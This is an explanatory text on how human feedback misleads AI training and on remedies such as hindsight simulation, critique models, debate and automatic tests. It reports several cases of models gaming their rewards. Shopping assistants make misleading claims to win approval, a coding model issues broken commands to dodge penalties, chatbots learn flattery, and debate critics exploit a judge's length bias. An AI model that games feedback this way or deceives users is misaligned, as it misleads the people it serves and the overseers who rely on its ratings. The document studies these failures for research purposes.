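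Since nobody can list every human bias, another option is to learn the biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to plan like simulated people with various biases, then used it to infer what those people wanted. The method still needed either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that people are close to rational, so it did not avoid the identification problem.

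Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact planning algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Better neural networks might reduce the loss. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, algorithms would need some built-in knowledge of how people err.

### What extra assumptions can buy

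Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning what people want is hopeless. People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. A developer can build such assumptions into a learner explicitly.

Even a weak assumption can exclude the most extreme explanations. If Dana is right more often than wrong when she has time to check, she is not anti-rational. A stronger assumption might be that a choice was a mistake if she would reverse it after learning a relevant fact. This would distinguish a taste for confident answers from a false belief about their accuracy. But Dana's behaviour can't show whether the assumption is right.

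Observing a person's reasoning as well as their actions could in principle help a learner correct for their errors. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice plays poker against Bob and decides to call, meaning that she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want to win money and think her cards are better, or she may want Bob to win so that he feels flattered and think, from his confident manner, that his cards are better. She calls in both cases, but the rewards are opposite. A learner that could observe the steps of her reasoning could tell whether she had relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. But it would still have to know what each step meant, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

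Treating people as irrational is also risky. If a system infers what someone wants and that they are bad at pursuing it, overriding their decisions can increase its expected return. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this follows from their model unless another of the system's goals protects people's control over their own choices. A chatbot that learns to discount mistaken complaints might also discount correct ones.

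Developers could also look for evaluators' errors by collecting several kinds of feedback. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) distinguishes feedback that shows a system what to do, such as a demonstration or a correction, from feedback that evaluates what it did, such as a comparison or switching it off. Someone who rates confident answers highly might remove the confident phrases when editing an answer. The developer would then see a possible bias that ratings alone would not reveal.

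Collecting more kinds of feedback doesn't show a developer which kind is right. Suppose the true value of confidence to a user is u, and ratings have a bias of b while edits have a bias of c. Ratings then measure u + b and edits measure u + c. The developer has two measurements and three unknowns, and can find u only by assuming something about one of the biases, such as that edits are unbiased. Combining kinds of feedback also fails when the same mistake affects all of them. Shaheen and colleagues found that people's beliefs influenced all three kinds they tested: comparisons, corrections to a route and decisions to switch the system off.

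Developers can also use what psychologists already know about human error. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues did this for people who give in to temptation. In one of their examples, someone walking towards a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in, although another branch of the shop was closer to where they started. An algorithm that assumes people choose rationally apart from random errors has trouble explaining why they chose the more distant branch. An algorithm that allows for temptation can infer that they meant to go to the café and might prefer a route that avoids doughnuts.

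This lets the algorithm correct for a specific error without having to discover it. It works only if the error takes the same form in the new setting. Lindner and El-Assady argue that models of evaluators need to vary with the person and the situation, and to change over time as people learn about the system. They concede that more realistic models will probably make learning harder. They also report that existing methods do much worse when their assumptions about people are false, although the benchmark they cite uses simulated errors, not data from real people.

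Suppose a developer finds that a confident tone adds 2 points to ratings on questions with known answers, whether or not the answer is right. The developer could subtract 2 points from the rating of every confident answer to other questions. If the bias on those questions is 3 points, the correction removes most of it. If the bias is zero because the evaluators are experts, the correction creates a 2-point bias against confident answers. The system will also learn to exploit any error that the correction leaves out, so if a confident tone no longer raises its ratings, it may start adding unnecessary references instead.

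## Asking again after the consequences are known

A developer can also change what evaluators know when they give a rating, without trying to correct their biases. Someone who has just read a chatbot's advice about a mortgage can only guess how it will work out, but after five years of payments they can judge it from experience. An early rating depends partly on that guess, so a system can earn a higher rating by making the guess more optimistic.

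*RLHS*, or reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), proposes asking for the rating after the consequences are known, and simulating them so that nobody has to wait. The shopping assistants that later made misleading claims in *Machine Bullshit* came from this project.

### Rating a prediction and rating an outcome

The paper distinguishes two values that a rating could measure. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as a television having an 8K screen or not having one:

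foresight value = sum over all s of (user's belief in s after the advice) × (expected utility given s)

hindsight value = sum over all s of (simulator's probability of s) × (expected utility given s)

The two values differ only in whether they use the user's probabilities or the simulator's. The system's advice can change the user's beliefs, which can raise the foresight value without benefiting the user. The advice can't affect the simulator's probabilities if the simulator isn't given it.

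Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, but the only television on sale is listed without its resolution. One in five televisions listed this way is 8K. Buying an 8K television is worth 1 to the shopper, buying one that isn't 8K is worth -1, and leaving without buying is worth 0.

| Advice | Shopper's belief that it has 8K | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 20% | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
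| Exaggerated | 90% | Buys | 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6 |

Training on immediate ratings favours the exaggeration, and training on hindsight ratings favours the candid answer.

This shopper is missing a fact about the future, whereas the evaluator in the example of hidden error messages was missing a fact about what the system had already done.

### How the simulation works

The method adds two steps to ordinary RLHF, between the system's output and the evaluator's report:

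1. The assistant talks to a user and gives advice.
2. The user decides what to do, such as which product to buy.
3. A world model, which is an AI model that predicts what happens next, simulates the outcome of that decision.
4. The evaluator sees the outcome and then says how satisfied they are, or which of two assistants they prefer.

Developers can keep the simulator independent by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The assistant's advice still affects the outcome through the user's decision, as it should. But once the user has decided, further praise for the product can't improve the simulated outcome.

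An error in the simulator does not always restore the incentive to raise expectations. If the simulator assigned a 40% chance to the television having an 8K screen, the hindsight value of the purchase would be -0.2, and training would still favour candour. At 60%, the value would be 0.2, and training would favour the exaggeration. The assistant can't cause such an error, but it can learn to steer users towards whatever the simulator overrates.

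The evaluator also remembers the conversation, so their rating reflects both the conversation and the outcome. A charming assistant may therefore still get a higher rating for its charm. Waiting until the outcome is known removes only the part of that increase that came from false hopes about the result.

Liang and colleagues prove a theorem about how much of the future an evaluator has to see. It assumes that the evaluator chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula and that each step into the future counts for less than the one before by a factor g. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the unseen remainder can change the difference between two results by at most:

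g^(N+1) × (highest reward - lowest reward)/(1 - g)

Without any hindsight, the bound is close to the largest possible difference, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. For a mortgage with monthly steps and g = 0.99, a borrower who gives a rating after one year may not yet have seen as much as 88% of the possible difference (0.99^13). After 20 years, the figure is about 9%. The theorem supports waiting, but it doesn't account for a simulator's mistakes or an evaluator who misjudges what they see.

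### The utility score

To find out whether users were better off, the researchers needed a measure that didn't depend on satisfaction. Each simulated shopper had one required feature and usually wanted the lowest price. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an item without the feature scored -1. Anyone who bought a suitable item scored:

utility = (price of the cheapest suitable item)/(price paid)

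Suppose a shop has televisions with the required feature at $450 and $600, and one without it at $300:

| Purchase | Utility |
|---|---|
| Suitable television at $450 | 450/450 = 1 |
| Suitable television at $600 | 450/600 = 0.75 |
| Nothing | 0 |
| Unsuitable television at $300 | -1 |

The score is crude. Buying nothing scores 0 whether or not the shop had something suitable, so an assistant that wrongly says nothing is suitable gets the same score as one that says so correctly. Overpaying never takes the score below 0. But the score records the facts a shopper would want to know.

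The researchers trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses, using 10,000 comparisons for each. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the users and the outcomes and supplied the feedback. With immediate feedback, the Llama-2 shopping assistant's average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from -1 to 1, but its users' utility fell to -0.71. When the simulated users gave feedback after seeing the outcomes, utility rose to 0.18. It still rose to 0.12 when the assistant's own, weaker model simulated those outcomes.

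Training with hindsight on shopping alone also seemed to make the assistants more accurate on other tasks. On a set of tests for invented information, where higher scores are better, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

### What people said before and after

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people recruited online. In each of 10 shopping scenarios, 10 people used the version trained on immediate feedback and 10 used the version trained with hindsight. Participants received a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and could ask the assistant about that feature and the price before deciding. They then rated it from 1 to 5.

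Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. Those choices determined the regret rate.

| Average result | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who had only the immediate ratings would have concluded that the assistants were equally good, because a difference of 0.05 is well within chance with about 100 people in each group. For the ordinary assistant, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with utility, so the people it served badly were about as pleased as the others.

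The experiment shows that one fact can change a rating, but the setting was unusually favourable to finding this effect. Participants had no use for an 8K television and spent no money on one. The researchers assigned each person a single requirement and told them minutes later whether the item met it, whereas real purchases disappoint buyers in ways they did not think to specify. Participants who had just learned that they bought the wrong item may also have felt that they should lower their score when asked to rate the service again.

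All the feedback used to train both assistants, including the one labelled RLHF, came from a language model standing in for people. To check that model, the researchers had 30 people judge each of 10 training scenarios. The model agreed with the majority in all 10, but 10 cases are too few to rule out a true agreement rate of about 75%. Its decisions about what to buy matched people's 95% of the time.

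### Good advice that turns out badly

An evaluator who knows the outcome may rate advice higher or lower because of luck. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from -3 to 3, students rated the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and -0.05 when the man died.

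The physician knew the same facts in both versions, and so did the students. Each student judged both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) replicated the study with 692 people who each saw only one version, and found larger differences, about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. The effect appeared even among people who said outcomes shouldn't count.

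The effect of luck on ratings does less damage to a learning system than to a surgeon on trial, because the system learns from many cases and luck varies between them. If every successful operation is rated 0.85 and every death -0.05, an operation with an 8% death rate averages 0.78 and one with a 30% death rate averages 0.58. The safer operation gets the higher average, even though each rating depends on luck.

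Averaging ratings fails when the rating scale can't record how bad an outcome is. Suppose people give financial advice a thumbs up if they come out ahead. One tip has a 95% chance of gaining $100 and a 5% chance of losing $5,000, an average loss of $155. Another has a 70% chance of gaining $100 and otherwise gains nothing and loses nothing, an average gain of $70. The first tip gets a thumbs up from 95% of users and the second from 70%, so training favours the tip that loses money on average.

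Baron and Hershey also describe when it makes sense to judge decisions by their outcomes. A judge who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can learn something about it from the result, and this is especially useful if the decision maker has a reason to deceive the judge. The shopping assistant fits this description well, since it could see every product's features and was rewarded for the shopper's approval.

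Knowing the outcome can also distort people's memory of what was predictable. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), first published in 1975, reports experiments in which students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students also read how the event had supposedly ended, and most of these reports were false. Students who weren't given an ending put the chance of a British victory at 34%, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely when they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students who tried to answer as if they didn't know the ending overestimated what they would have known.

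Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt in 2021, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts, in 2024 and 2025.

If the effect is real, it makes honest statements of uncertainty hard to rate. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a buyer that a used car has a 20% chance of needing a new gearbox. If the gearbox fails, the buyer may feel that the risk was obvious and that the chatbot understated it. If the gearbox lasts, the warning may seem exaggerated. These errors have opposite effects on what the chatbot learns, but if buyers are angrier about failures than about needless warnings, it will learn to exaggerate risks.

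The developer can avoid part of this problem by asking buyers "How well has the car served you?" instead of "Was this good advice?" The outcome only partly reveals whether the advice was good, but the first question is about the outcome itself, which is closer to underlying utility. The developer can then average the answers over many buyers who received similar advice, so nobody has to judge whether the chatbot should have known.

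### Whether the advice made the difference

The answer to even this simpler question changes if people get used to their circumstances. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user and chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive during conversations, but the benefit faded with repeated use and their psychosocial health did not improve. A later rating would correct for the novelty in this case, but it could hide a real loss in others. For example, someone who moved to a noisy street on a chatbot's advice might no longer notice how badly they sleep. A rating given years later also relies on memory, which tends to leave out how long things lasted.

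The user also has to work out which consequences came from the advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice, but so did 59.5% of the control group.

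The advice lowered well-being slightly at first, but at the follow-up three weeks later, the advice group did not differ from the control group, who had talked about gardening. Someone who felt better after receiving advice might sincerely have thanked the chatbot, even though the control group felt just as well. Within the advice group, however, people reported higher well-being at the follow-up if the chatbot had known personal details about them.

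Researchers could see this because they had assigned people to groups at random. Ibrahim and colleagues also randomly assigned 1,400 people, some to a group that used no AI, and so could link using an agreeable chatbot to slightly lower satisfaction with other people. A user who finds their friends a little less rewarding has no obvious reason to think a chatbot is the cause.

Such comparisons require many people and several weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two kinds of advice at the usual significance level, a developer would need about 1,570 people for each kind. That would produce one comparison, while a reward model learns from thousands.

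Simulated tasks can remove luck more easily. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trains AI agents to run simulated businesses, where a decision about stock may benefit the business weeks later. The researchers restore the business to a particular morning and let the agent continue from there four times, with the same history and chance events each time. Any difference in the results then comes from the agent's decisions.

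Delayed rewards can still give a system little to learn from. The agents initially beat a reference run in as few as 4.2% of cases. At that rate, all four attempts fail 84% of the time. If success is the only thing rewarded, four failures all earn the same reward, so the system can't learn from them which attempt was better.

### Training on what users do later

Companies that learn from real users mostly watch what people do next instead of asking for a second rating. Cursor, which makes the code editor used in METR's trial, trained one of its models on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. It reported that this model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that programmers accepted them 28% more often. Acceptance is close to an immediate rating, because programmers decide before they have seen how well the code works over time.

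*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a later system at the same company that learns from users' subsequent responses. In a test against the previous version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Whether an edit stays in the code is better evidence of its quality than whether the user accepted it, but an edit that stays can still contain a bug that nobody has found.

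The model learned to exploit these signals too. The company at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed both behaviors and changed the reward.

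Thumbs-up ratings can instead discourage a chatbot from asking clarifying questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in public use, found that people seldom gave a thumbs up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so a model trained on these ratings favoured long answers over questions. People also tended to click at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and compliments, so the model learned to favour flattery. The developers used the ratings as one of several scores for ranking answers, but not directly as a reward.

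Cursor gets feedback within an hour of an edit and can release a new version every five hours. If the outcome took three weeks to appear, Cursor could release more than 100 newer versions before it could score the first one. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a complete result.

Advertisers have long had to deal with delayed outcomes, since a customer may buy something weeks after seeing an advertisement. *DMRL* (2026) reviews their methods. One approach corrects for purchases that haven't happened yet. If 60% of eventual buyers usually buy within a week, a 6% purchase rate after one week suggests a final rate of 10%. When comparing two advertisements, this works only if both have the same pattern of delay. Another approach uses early behaviour to predict the later outcome. This again trains the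 system on a prediction, but developers can check that prediction against what eventually happens.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) applies the predictive approach to chatbots. A language model estimates from a conversation the probability that the user will send another message within three days. Given one user who came back and one who didn't, it assigns the higher probability to the one who came back about 67% of the time. For 43 pairs of chatbot strategies from real experiments, the researchers also compared the model's predictions with the share of users still active after seven days. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) similarly trains a recommendation system on what users do after a click, as a proxy for whether they return.

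Whether a user comes back is a real consequence of an answer, but not the one most users care about. Someone who gets a complete answer to a tax question may have no reason to return for a year, and daily visits can come from dependence on the chatbot. A system trained on return visits could learn to give slightly incomplete answers.

### Consequences that never reach the evaluator

Waiting helps only if the evaluator eventually finds out what happened. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If the assistant had wrongly told them that no product was suitable, they would have gone on believing it.

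Liang and colleagues show a related failure in an assistant trained with hindsight. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had two, at $950 and $770, but the assistant said only the $950 one had adjustable racks. The customer bought it, for a utility of 770/950 = 0.81. The simulated outcome covered only the purchased item, so the customer would have seen a dishwasher with adjustable racks and had no reason to complain.

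The paper calls this partial hindsight and compares it with oracle hindsight, in which the evaluator receives full information about the outcome. A simulation can provide this information because its designers wrote the list of products. Outside a simulation, nobody has a complete list of the jobs a user could have taken or the treatments that might have worked better.

Some harms also change the standard people would use to recognise them. The Claude users who had adopted false beliefs would probably rate themselves satisfied again a month later, unless something had contradicted those beliefs. A patient who stops taking a blood pressure drug on a chatbot's advice may feel better for years because its side effects have gone, and give the advice the highest rating each time they are asked.

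## Helping people evaluate results they cannot judge alone

A patient who feels better without a blood pressure drug could learn more from a blood pressure monitor than from waiting. Developers can similarly help evaluators while they judge a result, usually by having a second AI system check the first one's work. The second system can supply information the evaluators lack, but it may also be wrong or persuade them of something false.

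### An assistant for each harder task

Recursive reward modelling starts by training a system on tasks that people can judge. That system helps people evaluate a more capable system's work on a harder task, and the more capable system then helps them evaluate work on the next. The method relies on work being easier to evaluate than to produce at every step.

Leike and colleagues give the example of a system that writes fantasy novels. Having people read every novel in full would be very expensive, so AI assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so they can train the assistants with ordinary feedback and then use the assistants' reports to judge the novel.

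The assistants have to check every quality that matters. Suppose none of them checks whether the novel is original. Copying a chapter from a famous book raises the prose score by 0.2 points and lowers the novel's originality by 1 point. A novel with ten copied chapters then scores 2 points more but is worth 8 points less, so training would encourage copying. If originality improved the prose score, training would make the novels more original instead. Training can therefore raise or lower an unchecked quality, depending on how it affects the qualities that are scored.

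Leike and colleagues suggest having one system propose a list of things to check and another look for gaps in it. This helps unless both systems overlook the same thing.

Mistakes may also build up along the chain. Let d be the error that each step adds, and m the factor by which the previous step's error carries over:

error at step k = d + m × (error at step k - 1)

Suppose d is 1 point and the chain starts with an error of 1 point. If m is 0.5, the error stays below 2 points however long the chain gets. If m is 1.5, the error reaches 13.2 points by the fifth step. Leike and colleagues call it an open question whether errors accumulate, and suggest using several systems at each step or training some to look for mistakes. People also do a smaller share of the evaluation at each step, so they have fewer chances to notice a problem.

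Work by Engels and colleagues, cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), gives a reason for caution. In 2025, they tested oversight in four games and found that it succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

### Machine-written criticism

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested one step of this idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* by training language models to point out flaws in short summaries. One summary gave the setting of a story about a king as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. An evaluator who had missed this could easily confirm it by checking the story.

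Evaluators who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to be deliberately misleading. But finding more flaws does not necessarily make an evaluator's overall verdict more accurate, since they may give too much weight to a small flaw.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. However, their ability to describe a summary's flaws did not clearly catch up with their ability to tell whether it had any. An assistant may therefore have information that it does not give the evaluator.

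OpenAI later applied the method to computer code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. The contractors also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers then trained a model called CriticGPT on people's ratings of critiques of these programs.

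Other contractors reviewed the programs without help. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. For ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. These preferences are also satisfaction reports, but the raters could check the critiques against a description of a known bug.

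CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques were more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, partly because they often deleted its comments.

Both of the study's test sets contained only programs with known bugs, but false alarms matter more when most programs are sound. Suppose a critic reports a serious bug in 90% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones. If half of all programs are faulty, 82% of its reports are correct. If only 5% are faulty, 19% are correct. As programs improved, a larger share of the critic's reports would therefore be wrong, unless it also raised false alarms less often.

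### Evidence without a verdict

Evaluators' judgments also depend on which parts of an assistant's work they see. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini's answers. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with high-quality labels.

An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right about 71.3% and the AI about 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be slightly smaller.

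The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 difficult sentences, only search results with selected quotations, shown without reasoning or a verdict, significantly improved accuracy. When the fact-checker's own verdict was right, this help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, raters with this help still did about as well as unaided raters.

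Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict reached up to 86% accuracy when it was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, and the gain and loss roughly cancelled out. Showing raters an argument for each verdict, as in a one-round debate, brought no improvement.

Combining the AI's confident verdicts with a majority vote of raters who had seen the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy. In a later round, the raters had more practice and were much more accurate without help. The evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A developer who tested the assistant once and kept using it could reduce the quality of the ratings.

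### Debates between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, partly because they expected it to be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. In early experiments, short debates didn't help people answer reading questions, but debates in later studies worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not.

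*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one AI adviser. The benefit was largest, at 15.2%, for people with mainstream beliefs, who presumably had fewer false beliefs to correct.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that collected 507 human judgements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Participants in the debate group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to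 chance.

The debate group's initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only made people abandon their first answers and guess, their accuracy would still have risen by 8.7 points, more than half of the actual gain. Judging by the percentages, the group had about 92 people, too few to distinguish 57.6% reliably from guessing.

Combining several people's judgements improved accuracy. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges' votes, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate in groups did not improve accuracy further. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after the debate were also more accurate, at 75.0% compared with 61.3% for all judgements in that analysis, but they made up only 27.6% of the total.

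The comparison with a single adviser depends heavily on how often the adviser is wrong. Carro and colleagues assigned it the false answer half the time, so someone who always believed it would be right only half the time. More generally, suppose an AI system's own answer is right on a share q of questions, and evaluators judge correctly with probability a on those questions and b on the others:

accuracy = qa + (1 - q)b

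In this invented example, the debate makes people less likely to accept the system's answer whether it is right or wrong:

| Kind of help | a | b | Accuracy if q is 50% | Accuracy if q is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 95% | 20% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Debate | 80% | 70% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

The debate gives better results only if the system is right less than about 77% of the time. But people's accuracy on the system's wrong answers matters more in training than this suggests, because training can lead the system to give more wrong answers that people accept.

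In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a case closer to ordinary use. They told 192 people that an AI model was usually right, then asked each person four questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The model's answer was right on three of the four. Everyone could question the model, and half first read arguments for both possible answers.

People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had not. Always accepting the model's answer would have been right 75% of the time. Overall, the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved, but they did help when the model was wrong. This last finding came from an analysis the researchers had not planned, so it needs repeating.

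In a second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and could spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received an AI-written list of points to check. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. An evaluator who already expects a wrong answer to be right can find plenty of support for it in 20 minutes of searching.

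### Training evaluators and changing the question

Developers can also change what they ask people to judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used a delivery game to test whether they could make people's choices fit the formula a learning algorithm assumes (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*). The researchers wanted some participants to compare routes by total reward and others to compare them by regret, which is how far a route's decisions fell short of the best available ones.

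The researchers tried three changes. In the first, they showed people the calculated value of each path. In the second, they trained people to calculate it themselves. In the third, they changed only the question, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making. They then checked how often the learned reward led to nearly the best possible behaviour.

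| Change | Intended formula | People with the change | Choices fitted the formula better | Learned reward worked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the values | Summed reward | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the values | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | No, it worked worse |
| Training in the same game | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in a different game | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | Yes |
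| Training in a different game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Summed reward | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the values had a clear effect, but it is impractical because the developer would already need to know the reward the algorithm is supposed to learn. Training is more practical, though learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game seemed to tire people. Changing the question is easiest, but its effects were small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with an element of chance, one question moved people significantly towards a formula other than the intended one.

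The training and question experiments had only nine or ten people per group. Each person in the training experiment compared 50 pairs of routes, and the statistical tests compared individual choices. Choices by the same person tend to be similar, so the results are probably less certain than the tests indicate.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is plausible in the game because the researchers had taught everyone what each coin and step was worth. A clearer question then improves measurement by telling people which aspect of the route to report on. For example, winning the lottery is better than losing, but buying the ticket may still have been a bad decision. Someone asked only "Which do you prefer?" has to guess whether the question is about the decision or the result.

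Chatbot users have no such list of values, so it is harder to tell whether training has made their reports more accurate or taught them to give answers that fit the algorithm's assumptions. If a developer trains raters to count correctness twice as much as kindness, their scores will agree more closely, and they will pass any check in which they rate old items again. But a user who wanted comfort may still value kindness more. The raters would then be reliably applying the developer's values, which may be reasonable for medical facts but does not measure what the user wants any better.

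After people were trained in the same game, their choices matched the summed-reward formula better, but the algorithm learned a worse reward from them. The researchers attribute this to the known problem that choices based on summed reward don't always identify the true reward. Developers should therefore test whether the resulting system works better, as well as whether raters follow the instructions.

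### When an automatic test can replace the evaluator

An automatic check can replace a satisfaction report when someone can state in advance what counts as success and passing the check requires doing the task properly.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show how much such a test can help. They trained a model from the Gemini family on competition-style mathematics problems in three ways. In the first, a weaker AI judge set the reward. In the second, a critic also argued to that judge that the model's solution was wrong. In the third, the reward came from an automatic check of the final answer.

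| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge who also read a critique | 74.7% |
| Automatic check | 77.3% |

With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. Adding the critic kept accuracy near its peak for much longer, which helps because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

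The automatic check graded only the final answer, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning earned full marks. A student who wanted to learn the method would not be satisfied with such a solution. The model trained with the check also had a larger gap between its reward on training problems and on new ones than models trained with an AI judge. Correct rewards on training problems therefore do not guarantee that a model will do equally well on others.

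Software tests can also miss errors because they try only some of the possible inputs. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has an 82% chance of passing 20 randomly chosen tests, and a 95% chance of catching the problem requires 299 tests. Training makes this worse if the system learns to pass the particular tests used in training, as the models in the study by Wen and colleagues did when only the two easiest tests counted.

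Tests also don't measure whether other programmers can understand the code, or whether the user asked for the right feature. If test results are the whole reward, the AI system isn't rewarded for these qualities, as with originality in the novel. A developer can instead use tests for what they measure well and ask people about the rest. Test results can also give those people information they would otherwise lack.

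### When the assistant persuades instead of informing

An assistant that learns from people's approval has the same incentive as the system it checks, so adding one may leave people with two persuasive systems instead of one.

Debate is meant to prevent this by rewarding an opponent for exposing mistakes. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the AI judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, its author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. But the judge favoured length, so in early trials the critic learned to write ever longer critiques and soon won almost every time.

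Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this problem but left the critic less room to explain complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach systems to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions of this kind. Their judge was an AI model, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would resist a critic trained to win. The human experiments by Carro and colleagues don't show this either, because their debaters had no such training and might have been more persuasive with it.

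Another safeguard is to have the assistant give people evidence they can check and let them judge for themselves. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a program made sure that quotations came from the web pages they cited. This stops an assistant from inventing a source, but the assistant could still quote only sources that support one side.

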